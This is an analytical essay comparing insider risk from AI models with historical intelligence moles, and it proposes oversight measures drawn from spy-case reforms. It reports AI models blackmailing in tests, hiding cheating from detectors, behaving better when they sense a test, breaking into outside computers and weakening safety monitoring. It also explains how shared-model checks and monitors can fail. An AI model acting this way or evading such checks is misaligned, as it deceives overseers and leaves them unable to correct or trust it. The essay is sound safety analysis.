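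An AI system's lack of a foreign paymaster is only partly reassuring, because a spy or a hostile state could still make use of the system. In a shorter article, RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer warn that a hostile state could subvert an AI system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares an AI safety assessment with British guidance on human insiders, and finds that the assessment overlooked the possibility that an AI might help a malicious employee or influence an honest one.

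Deterrence works less well on a model. Ames and Hanssen both described checks that might have deterred them, but they had something to lose. Martin and Mercer find it unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI accountable, and suggest deterring the outsiders who might tamper with it.

A model has the clear advantage that researchers can copy and retest it. The CIA could not erase Ames's memory of his 1991 polygraph and repeat the test with a better-informed examiner. Researchers can put a model in the same situation a hundred times and change one detail, as Anthropic did when it removed the threat that the model would be replaced. But the results apply only to the version they tested. New data, an upgrade or a series of small changes to the model's instructions could alter how it behaves.

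Researchers can also inspect part of what happens inside a model. Anthropic has identified internal patterns that stand for particular ideas and affect what Claude does next. Once the pattern for France is active, for example, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital or currency. These patterns play no role in most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, so inspecting them gives only a partial view.

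Even a partial view of a model's internal activity can reveal something that its answers leave out. Graves describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and a tool that translates its internal activity into words suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. The CIA had no comparable tool for Ames. But a clean result from such a tool could mislead people who take it as proof of honesty, as Ames's polygraph results did.

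A model also acts far more often than a person. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes AI agents as combining an insider's broad access with an outsider's ability to act on a large scale, which could overwhelm security methods that depend on human labour. Suppose a model writes 2,000 summaries a day and slants one in a thousand. A reviewer who reads 20 a day at random would take about 50 days, on average, to read a slanted one. By then the model would have produced about 100, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the slant.

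An AI model's work leaves records, and a consistent slant might be easier to detect across 100,000 summaries than in the few reports one analyst writes. Hanssen's searches also left records, but nobody read them. The volume of a model's work therefore helps the organisation detect a slant only if it examines that work systematically.

The final difference is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it, which weakens the advantage of retesting. In the 2025 experiment, models misbehaved less when they suspected the scenario was fake, according to Salib. Graves reports that the internal activity of two later Claude models suggested they believed they were being tested more often than they said. Human insiders know when they are taking a polygraph, but investigators can also watch them covertly at work. The closest equivalent for a model would be a test it could not tell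 from real work.

Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. This suggests that its perfect score was partly misleading, but that most of the improvement over Claude Opus 4, whose rate was 96 per cent, was real. Neither conclusion is certain, because suppressing part of a model's internal activity may also change its behaviour in other ways.

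### Overeager agents and the objection about motive

The main objection to comparing AI with moles is that most recorded AI failures look nothing like betrayal. Google DeepMind analysed a million tasks performed by coding agents, which write and run software. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most of the events DeepMind's monitoring system flagged did not come from hostile intent. Often the agent had misunderstood its instructions or was too eager to achieve what the user wanted.

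Tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving support the same conclusion. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* describes a May 2026 evaluation of Google's Gemini models that found no unprompted scheming in a realistic internal setting. Scheming or sabotage appeared in some tests, but only when the prompts encouraged the model to act independently, think about its own situation or pursue hidden goals. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* observes that the dangers associated with scheming may not arise in practice if AI agents have no motivation of their own.

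The Google review is limited because the company was examining its own agents, Shah and Flynn give no exact proportion, and a monitoring system can flag only what it recognises. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the company believed in June that truly dangerous autonomous agents did not yet exist, but more serious incidents followed that summer, in which agents broke into other organisations' computers. Still, dismissing the whole review because a clever schemer would have stayed hidden repeats Angleton's reasoning. The evidence suggests that a typical failure comes from overeagerness.

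An organisation that treated every misread instruction as a sign of disloyalty would waste its investigators' time and might overlook a simple fix, such as clearer instructions. Graves herself expects most anomalies in AI systems to have innocent explanations.

A failure can do enormous damage even when no hostile intelligence service is behind it, as the Curveball case showed. If an AI model held a similar position, a false claim from it could spread just as widely.

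Curveball's case only partly answers the objection, because he lied on purpose. The WINPAC analysts who believed him more closely resemble an overeager AI. They explained away the warnings about him while trying to make sense of what Iraq was doing, but the WMD Commission did not find that they had set out to deceive anyone.

Motive affects how easily an organisation can correct the fault. Philby and Hanssen both tried to stay ahead of the evidence against them. When WINPAC analysts questioned people who had known Curveball in Iraq, they accepted what they heard and stopped believing him. An overeager model would probably respond to good evidence much as those analysts did, if someone thought to look for it. A scheming model might try to stop anyone from finding it.

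## What changes when one AI model fills many roles

An organisation that doubts an AI model's work would normally ask someone else to check it, but the checker is increasingly another copy of the same model. Suppose a drug company wants to know whether a new medicine is safe. One copy gathers the trial data, a second analyses them, a third reviews the analysis for mistakes, and a fourth advises the directors whether to go ahead. The company appears to have four steps, each of which could catch an error in the others. These roles correspond roughly to the functions of an intelligence service.

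| Intelligence function | AI role | Typical work | What a shared fault could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathering data | Searching records, running experiments | Leave out the evidence that would expose the fault |
| Analysis | Research and analysis | Writing code, interpreting results | Build the error into the conclusion |
| Counterintelligence | Monitoring and evaluation | Reviewing other copies' actions, grading their work | Let the faulty work through |
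| Informing policymakers | Advice | Summarising findings, recommending a decision | Assure managers that the conclusion is sound |

Soviet intelligence needed five agents in different offices to reach most of the British system, whereas a company can put one model in all four roles by writing four sets of instructions.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose each of the four steps is a check that misses 10 per cent of faults. If the checks are independent, so that a miss by one does not make a miss by the next more likely, the chance that all four miss the same fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

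Now suppose one model staffs all four. Let *p* be the chance that this model is misaligned, and *c* the chance that, if it is, it defeats every check it staffs. Let *q* be the ordinary miss rate of each check and *n* the number of checks. The chance that they all fail together is

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*q*ⁿ

The first term covers a misaligned model, and the second covers a sound model that makes ordinary mistakes. If *p* is 5 per cent, *c* is 50 per cent, *q* is 10 per cent and *n* is 4, the first term is 0.025 and the second is 0.000095. The total is about 2.5 per cent, roughly 250 times the figure for independent checks. The values of *p* and *c* are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones.

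Nearly all of that 2.5 per cent comes from the first term, which contains neither *q* nor *n*. The company could add six more checks by the same model, or halve the miss rate of every check, and the total would still be about 2.5 per cent.

Replacing one of the four with an independent check helps much more. If that check misses 10 per cent of faults, the total falls to about 0.26 per cent. This assumes that the check finds faults the model has tried to hide as often as it finds ordinary mistakes. If it misses half of the hidden faults, the total is about 1.3 per cent, half the original risk.

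Someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely can put in lower numbers. With *p* at 1 per cent and *c* at 10 per cent, the total is about 0.11 per cent, or 11 times the independent figure. The first term is the larger one unless *pc* falls below about one in 10,000.

Using one model would also change how failures are distributed. If 10,000 faults pass through four independent checks, the company should expect one to escape. With one shared model, there is a 97.5 per cent chance that the results are about that good, and a 2.5 per cent chance that the model lets through every fault it has some reason to protect. A misaligned model could still catch ordinary mistakes, so the company could not tell from a good record on those whether its model was misaligned.

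### How much work one model already does

AI companies have gone further than most in giving one model several jobs. In June 2026, The Next Web published an article titled *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae reported in October that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September.

Claude's large share of the code does not by itself mean that Anthropic depends on its judgement, because a person may have chosen what to build and read every line afterwards. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, tries to measure something closer to dependence. It looks at how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does and how far people still direct it.

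The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August 2026 Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On the six-level scale that Anthropic used, "led" means that the AI completes most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

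Anthropic used Claude to produce this estimate too. The company sampled about 15,000 development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude evaluators then rated the level of automation. So the same model did much of the research, gathered evidence about its own part in it, and graded the result. Nothing suggests the estimate is wrong, and the separate evaluators may have removed some careless mistakes. But if Claude tends to overrate or underrate AI's contribution, the evaluators probably share that tendency.

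Claude also has some record as an adviser. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, when someone has to choose what to do next. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. If that improvement continues, researchers will have good reason to take Claude's advice more often, and so will get less practice at judging when to reject it.

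The CIA's plans of April 2026 combine several roles in one set of tools. Besides drafting and checking, the agency's AI co-workers would edit analysts' work for clarity, according to Graves. In the estimates on Iraq, the loss of a "probably" or a "suggests" changed what readers believed. An editing tool could do the same by cutting those words as clutter, and a checking tool built on the same model might rate the result as an improvement.

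Anthropic is an unusual case, because a company that makes a model has more reason than most to use it for everything. Many other organisations buy models from several suppliers, but this protects them only to the extent that the models fail in different ways.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The second term of the formula assumes that sound models make their mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, using existing results from two public multiple-choice leaderboards. One had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and the other, Helm, had 71 models answering 14,042.

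Two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the actual rate averaged 60 per cent. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Every pair on the larger leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 per cent of the pairs on Helm.

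Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially plausible, good models will tend to choose it, as good students would. A mistake in the answer key would also cause the best models' correct answers to be marked wrong on the same question. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones get far fewer such questions wrong. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so newer models may make fewer mistakes but still share most of them.

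These percentages cannot go directly into the formula because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the formula uses the chance that a second check misses a fault the first missed. Suppose, for illustration, that each later check misses half of what the earlier ones missed. The chance that all four miss a fault is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25 per cent, even if no model is misaligned. This is 125 times the figure for independent checks. With the earlier values for misalignment, the total rises from 2.5 to about 3.7 per cent.

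Kim and colleagues also tested how well models grade other models, which is close to the monitoring role in the table. They chose the most accurate model from each company as a judge and used its own answers as the answer key. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same error. In several cases the overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong.

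This can happen even if no judge favours related models, because a judge that does not know the right answer will reward a model that is wrong in the same way. The experiment is simpler than most real monitoring, though, where the checking model sees the other model's work and may notice a mistake in reasoning that it would have made on its own. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure of similarity, also found that AI judges favoured models like themselves and that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

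Giving each copy different instructions, so that one acts as a cautious lawyer and another as a hostile reviewer, may not make their answers much more varied. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that the code a model wrote was less varied than the code it had learned from. Changing the instructions, or the setting that makes a model's choices more random, did not solve the problem. A hostile reviewer may still find errors that a friendly one would let pass, but only if the model can recognise them.

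Kim and colleagues' last experiment concerned hiring, where it is easy to identify who suffers from shared errors. They had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had chosen independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. With the AI models, the figure was about 20 per cent. Many of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and sensible employers would agree about them. But an applicant whom the models had misjudged could apply to 20 firms and get nearly the same opinion from each.

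### Whether another vendor's model is independent

The leaderboard results suggest that buying the checking model from a different company helps with ordinary errors, but less than one might hope.

Kim and colleagues used a statistical method called regression to estimate the influence of each factor separately. On the larger leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 40 per cent of the time if they came from different companies and had different basic designs. The figure was about 54 per cent if they shared a company and a design. Chance alone would produce about 13 per cent, so changing both company and design removed only about a third of the agreement above chance. On Helm, changing the company lowered the rate from about 62 to 60 per cent.

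Accuracy mattered more on Helm. For two models from different companies that were both well above average in accuracy (by one standard deviation), the predicted agreement was about 74 per cent. A buyer who chooses the best models from two companies will get the fewest mistakes, but those models may be more likely to make the same ones. A weaker model might make different mistakes, but too many for anyone to use it as a check.

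A vendor's name is not a reliable guide to where a model came from. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions, so the figure does not rest on a few cases. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A buyer who had used one to check the other would have seemed to have two independent opinions, much as the 2002 estimate on Iraq seemed to have several independent sources.

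Models can also inherit traits from one another in ways that are hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave one model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. Traits passed only when the two models shared the same base, the trained model from which developers make more specialised versions.

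This is a good reason to prefer a checking model with a different base, and to find out what that base is. Two vendors may have built on the same freely available model. A vendor may also use one of its models to produce training material for the next, so the old and new versions could share a fault that nobody can find by reading the material.

Using separate vendors may protect more against misalignment than against ordinary mistakes, because a hidden aim that arose by accident in one company's training would not necessarily arise in another's. The grading experiment by Lynch and colleagues somewhat supports this. The protection is unlikely to be complete, because companies train their models in similar ways, and no company's models were immune in Anthropic's 2025 experiment.

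A second check is useful even if it is only partly independent. Suppose a second vendor's model misses 40 per cent of the faults that a misaligned model has hidden, four times the ordinary miss rate. With the earlier values, the chance of joint failure still falls from 2.5 to about 1 per cent. A company that assumed the second check was fully independent would calculate 0.26 per cent, and so underestimate its risk by a factor of about four.

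### Whether monitoring can make up for a shared model

An organisation might accept the risk of a shared model if it could watch the model closely enough. Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it monitors its models. According to IT之家, one system inspects actions before AI agents take them and can block or change them. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in total. Another system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) each week. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

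People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. That may be a sensible use of their time if the ranking is good, but if the AI model doing the ranking shared a blind spot with the agents it ranked, the worst cases might never reach the top 50. Reviewers couldn't detect this from the number of blocked actions, because that number includes only the dangers the system recognised.

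The company's search for past incidents is a better test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Assembling material to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, led staff to discover these transcripts in August, and they found a fourth incident among them. METR had not yet found anything itself.

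Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is evidence that Claude can find misbehaviour by other Claude models, at least when the signs are plain. But four known incidents make a small test, because a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about once in 16 tries. All four also happened in tests from the same outside partner, so a method that recognised them might miss other kinds of incident. The first scan is also reassuring because a program that looks for web addresses does not rely on Claude's judgement about what is suspicious, although it can find only what its designers thought to look for.

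Monitoring also helps only when it is running. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report covers a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the danger roughly as the formula does. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally, which is a judgement about *p*. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, which is a judgement about something close to *c*. Its case therefore depends more on the model being sound than on the company's ability to stop an unsound one. Claude reviews the risk assessment in a section of the report.

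METR staff also reviewed the assessment, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report “far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment” and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

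That is a serious finding for anyone who hopes monitoring will compensate for a shared model. If the risk is low because today's models cannot defeat every check, *c* will rise as the models improve, even if *p* stays the same. The company would have to strengthen its safeguards to keep the risk from rising.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They made their own judgements but relied on the company's account of the evidence, much as the State Department's analysts did when they read the Curveball reports. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

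In October, the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six staff from METR, an outside reviewer, could now use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. This access makes the reviewers much less dependent on what the company chooses to tell them.

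Readers outside Anthropic still have to take much on trust. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence was open to interpretation, and another expert might have read it differently, but the public has to rely on METR as a single trusted source.

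### Correlated error and deliberate coordination

Copies of a model can fail together without any of them trying to. Suppose the drug company's model never learned that the new medicine is dangerous when taken with a common painkiller. The copy that writes the analysis and the copy that reviews it will both miss the danger, though both would probably accept a correction from a pharmacist. This correlated error makes the second term in the formula larger than *q*ⁿ.

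Deliberate coordination would mean that the copies worked toward the same result, such as hiding a known danger from the directors. This raises *c*. The copies might send each other messages, but they might not need to. The reviewing copy could recognise a suspicious omission as one it would have made itself, for the same purpose, and let it pass. Keeping the copies apart could stop the messages, but it would not stop the reviewing copy from recognising the omission. The Cambridge Five likewise served Moscow while working largely apart.

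The leaderboard studies are evidence only of correlated error, because each model answered alone and had nothing to gain from being wrong. The grading experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes closer to showing coordination. Claude's honesty depended on the consequences of the grade even though the facts to be graded were the same, so ignorance cannot explain the difference. But the experiment shows only one copy favouring an outcome that the other might also have favoured, not two copies carrying out a plan together.

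The company could use the same approach to tell the two apart. It might plant 1,000 harmless errors in its reports, and another 1,000 that are equally hard to find but make the model look safer than it is. If the reviewing copies missed 100 of each, a shared blind spot would be the natural explanation. If they missed 100 of the first group and 400 of the second, the company would have reason to suspect that the model was protecting itself. Neither result would be conclusive, because a scheming model that recognised the test could report every planted error, and the second group might have been harder to find after all.

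Agreement between models is weak evidence of collusion. The Google and Writer models gave the same wrong answer to almost every question they both missed, on a test where neither could have benefited from agreeing. A common origin would be a much simpler explanation.

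## What intelligence services reformed, and what the reforms suggest for AI

An organisation that cannot prove its AI model is sound can still arrange its work so that a hidden fault does less damage. Intelligence services were in a similar position after each betrayal, because they had caught one mole but did not know whether there were others. They had to change how they handled trust in general.

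In October 1995 Deutch announced the CIA's reforms in response to the Ames case. After Hanssen's arrest, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General made 21 recommendations to the FBI. Four years later it checked the FBI's progress in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007). The failure over Curveball led to new rules for analysts.

### Bringing in outsiders

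The CIA and the FBI had lost years in the search for Ames partly because each worked alone. The reforms Deutch listed included a National Counterintelligence Center at the CIA, headed by a senior FBI officer who would have less reason to protect the CIA from embarrassment. In May 1995 Combest, the chairman of the House intelligence committee, said in *Aldrich Ames Spy Case* (1995) that the remedies adopted after Ames had improved counterintelligence. It was too soon to tell, because Ames had been in custody for only 15 months.

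More effort produced results. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the FBI greatly increased its resources for mole hunting between 1992 and 2001 and identified several people who had spied for Russia. But the new centre had little power over the FBI. When the FBI found that one of its own agents, Earl Pitts, was a spy, the centre asked to carry out the damage assessment. The FBI ignored the request and assessed its own losses. The long investigation of Brian Kelley, in which CIA officers were junior partners, also came after the reform. By 2007 the centre's successor was legally responsible for overseeing damage assessments.

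The inspectors who studied the Hanssen case wanted outsiders inside the FBI as well. The table shows eight of their main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Failure it answered | Position in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| A unit that only looks for moles in the FBI | The FBI assumed the mole was at the CIA | The FBI had just agreed, after years of disagreement |
| A senior counterespionage post for an officer from another agency | The same assumption | The FBI had asked the CIA for a candidate |
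| One central store of adverse information about staff | Nobody connected the warnings about Hanssen | Not in place; the FBI planned to finish the software by 2012 |
| Better repeat background checks | Hanssen had one in 25 years | Mixed |
| Detailed financial disclosure | Nobody asked about his cash | About 10,000 employees covered, with a target of 19,000 |
| Random polygraphs | He never took one | In place and growing |
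| Monitoring of computer searches | He searched for his own name | Better, but few staff had training in the system's security features |
| Rules for standing aside from an investigation | Managers held back because they might be suspects | In place since 2003 |

The inspectors found significant progress on most of the 21 recommendations, but some of the most important were still incomplete more than six years after Hanssen's arrest. The FBI had created the mole-hunting unit in 2002 and then given it two other programmes to run. The inspectors wanted staff to look for patterns in failed operations before anyone made an accusation, and people with other urgent work tend to put off that kind of search.

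For AI, the counterpart is a check that does not depend on the model being checked. Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check one another's outputs, and compare this to relying on colleagues to notice an insider. The comparison is imperfect because models from different vendors make many of the same mistakes, so a second model is less independent of the first than an FBI officer working at the CIA is of the CIA.

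The FBI's experience suggests two further conditions. The checkers need the authority to see the evidence, or they will end up like the centre that asked to examine the Pitts case. They also need to have no other job, because a team that both installs a model and looks for its faults will probably spend most of its time on installation.

Graves proposes an AI counterintelligence officer who would work for the agency, not the vendor. This officer would review what data each AI agent had opened, which reports it had helped shape, and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. Several American government bodies already test whether AI systems are safe, perform as specified or have been hacked, but Graves thinks none of them fully addresses whether a trusted system should keep its access.

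### Vetting sources, staff and models

The Ames case had shown that officers could keep using a source they doubted. Under the CIA's new system, analysts and counterintelligence officers helped validate a source from the beginning. Deutch also wanted to reward officers for the quality of the agents they recruited, since officers judged on the number of recruits have a reason to believe every volunteer.

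Outsiders cannot know how many bad sources this system caught. The reform seems never to have applied to Curveball, who would have been a good test of it. Deutch had changed the CIA's procedures, but Curveball's reports came from Germany through the Defense HUMINT Service.

Martin and Mercer sketch an equivalent of vetting for AI. A model card, in which a developer describes a model and its test results, would serve as a CV. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for each model. The data a model learned from would take the place of an applicant's associates. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that testers try to provoke misbehaviour (adversarial testing) in conditions like those in which the agency will use the model.

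Much of this information would come from the vendor. The FBI had a similar weakness in its repeat checks on staff, because the security officers who interviewed an employee received only the questionnaire the employee had filled in. A model could also arrive by a route the agency doesn't check, as Curveball did. An agency might carefully vet the models it buys but overlook the one inside its new search software.

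Vetting also goes out of date. After Hanssen's arrest, the number of people subject to the FBI's random and periodic polygraphs rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005. At least one spy still passed a polygraph. Leandro Aragoncillo, who had taken classified papers from the vice-president's office for Philippine officials, was tested in April 2004 when he applied to the FBI. He denied ever disclosing secrets, and the examiner saw no sign of deception.

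While the FBI tested more people, it investigated them less thoroughly. In December 2004, new government standards dropped interviews with references and neighbours unless something else had raised a concern, and the FBI adopted the change to reduce a backlog. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General did not call the standards unreasonable, but still wanted investigators to interview spouses and any relatives who worked for the FBI. Hanssen's wife and a relative of his who worked for the FBI had both known of warning signs.

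Graves proposes rechecking AI models periodically against new threats, changes in their training and newly discovered faults. Pistillo and colleagues want continuous checks instead of one decision at the time of purchase. Organisations should find repeated checks easier than the FBI did, because they can run thousands of automated tests overnight. But they will probably lack people who can interpret an odd result, as the FBI lacked trained security specialists. An untrustworthy model may also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

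Internal inspection could help with that problem. Graves argues that researchers can study a model's training data and partly translate its internal activity, so an agency that chose not to look would find that choice hard to defend later. In practice, the vendor has most of the technical knowledge and the agency has the classified work in which a fault would matter, so each would have to show the other something it normally protects.

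Inspection could also become less useful if a developer retrains a model every time the inspection tool finds something suspicious, because the model may learn only to avoid whatever the tool detects. Keeping at least one inspection method out of training would be sensible.

### Limits on access and audits of its use

After Ames, the CIA created a system that restricted who could see information from its most sensitive human sources. The inspectors wanted the FBI to adopt the same system, but the FBI chose to develop its own approach, which was still unfinished in 2007.

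The FBI also decided against tracking every classified paper document. The head of its Security Division argued that employees can memorize the most sensitive information, as Ana Montes had done. He preferred to spend the money on controlling digital files.

Aragoncillo's case tested several of these reforms together. He became an FBI intelligence analyst in New Jersey in July 2004. That November, a colleague walking past his desk saw that he had searched the FBI's case system for "Philippines" and "corruption", although his group worked on terrorism. She reported it the same day and mentioned that people had become more cautious since Hanssen.

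The security officer doubted that anyone would read forbidden files on a screen that faced the room. He promised to monitor the situation and did so by walking through the office a couple of times. He did not consider checking the system's search log.

In March 2005 another federal agency questioned Aragoncillo's role in an associate's immigration case. The FBI's Security Division passed this on as possible misconduct. Nobody audited his searches until July, eight months after his colleague had reported him. The audit exposed him almost at once, and the FBI arrested him in September. He had downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines.

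The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found mixed progress. The colleague's report suggests that staff had become more alert, and the FBI acted quickly once it had the audit. But the FBI had no rule requiring a check of the log after such a report. One case cannot show how often the reforms worked, because there would be no record of anyone they deterred from spying.

Martin and Mercer want to limit "privilege creep" in AI systems, which happens when someone gains new access without losing the old. They suggest a model might persuade a manager that it needs more access to do its work. Pistillo and colleagues call for monitoring that blocks harmful actions promptly, and for rules that define in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

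These limits are hard to maintain because organisations use AI partly because it can read more than people can. Withdrawing an AI's access is also more disruptive than withdrawing a person's. The FBI could arrest Aragoncillo and carry on, but an agency that suspended its main model might stop thousands of tasks at once. Its managers would therefore have a strong reason to accept an innocent explanation for suspicious behaviour.

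An automatic audit would leave less to their judgement. The inspectors recommended a program to detect employees searching for signs that they were under investigation. By analogy, an audit could start whenever a model opened files about its own testing or replacement that it did not need for its task.

### Warnings, recalls and dissent

Deutch said his most urgent task was to restore the CIA's credibility with its readers. Because officers had sent out reports from suspect sources without adequate warnings, he set up an outside review of sensitive human reporting under the National Intelligence Council, which also produces the joint estimates. Seven years later, the council described Curveball as credible in its estimate on Iraq. Curveball's reports came through a different agency and may have fallen outside the review, but the reform had clearly not made accurate descriptions of sources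 routine.

The rules became broader after the WMD Commission and a Senate committee examined the Iraq failure. In 2007 the director of national intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004, issued directives that require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and cite the reports they use. Citations should also make recalls easier, because an agency that withdraws a report can look for the papers that cited it.

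The National Intelligence Council also changed its estimates. The heads of the collecting agencies now had to assess the strengths and weaknesses of their own sources, and the council began to display disagreements prominently. Its 2007 estimate on Iran stated with high confidence that the country had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in the same passage that the Department of Energy and the council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. The department had been less willing to express doubts in 2002.

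That is evidence that the form of the estimates improved. It is harder to tell whether the rules would stop another Curveball, because if they worked, the false claim would never reach the president. Agencies could also do well under the old rules when they had good evidence. The Arms Control Association reports that the WMD Commission called the work on Libya a success story. American intelligence had by then penetrated the network that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a former Pakistani nuclear official, ran to obtain nuclear equipment. Even in Libya, the agencies seem to have been wrong about biological weapons.

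Graves wants agencies to track which products each AI model influences, so that they know which judgements to reopen if a model proves unreliable. The rules on sourcing suggest a fuller record, which would include the model's version, the reports it received, the ones it left out, and what people changed afterwards.

Such a record can show that a model worked on a paper, but not how much it influenced the conclusion. For example, an analyst might read an AI summary on Monday and write a paper without the model on Thursday. Labels also lose their value if every report carries the same one, so they would have to state what the model did.

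Recording dissent is simpler. If a human analyst or an unrelated model disagreed with the main model, readers should know. Agreement between two copies of one model should not count as separate support.

### Six months of skewed analysis

Graves imagines officials discovering that a model has distorted a stream of analysis for six months. The Ames inquiry offers a procedure they might follow. In March 1994 the CIA's director, R. James Woolsey, ordered an inventory of the classified information Ames might have had access to (Woolsey 1994, *Letter to Richard L. Haver from R. James Woolsey*). The damage assessment would build on that inventory.

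Suppose an agency learns on 1 September that its model has been playing down signs of trouble in a foreign missile programme since 1 March. The inventory contains 6,000 products. Most are papers the model worked on, but some are papers people wrote without it that cite its earlier work. The agency sorts them much as the Ames team sorted its sources.

| Group | Equivalent in the Ames case | Products | First step | Review |
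|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be skewed | Agents Ames admitted betraying who kept reporting | 300 on the missile programme | Warn all readers | Redo all 300 |
| Possibly skewed | Agents he might have betrayed or helped the KGB identify | 1,700 on related subjects, or citing the first group | Warn readers of the 60 most influential | Redo those 60 and a random 200 of the rest |
| Apparently sound | Agents Moscow had apparently never discovered | 4,000 on other subjects | No warning yet | Redo a random 300 |

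To find the 60 most influential products, the agency asks its readers which ones affected a major decision, as the CIA team did. It takes random samples of the rest because it cannot rely on memory for those. If the sample of 200 contains no skewed products, the agency can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1.5 per cent of that group are skewed, or about 25 of the remaining 1,640. A clean sample of 300 from the largest group would lower the limit to 1 per cent, or 40 products. If the reviewers found several skewed products in either sample, they would have to examine far more of that group.

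This plan means redoing 860 products, which would take 20 analysts about two months at one day per product. Redoing all 6,000 would take them well over a year.

The warnings should go out before the review is finished. Curveball's reports stayed in circulation for seven months while CIA managers hesitated. A warning is less disruptive than a withdrawal because it leaves the product available, and some of the 300 may be right despite the skew. If a new analysis changes the main conclusion, the agency recalls the old version and tells readers what changed. Otherwise, it removes the warning.

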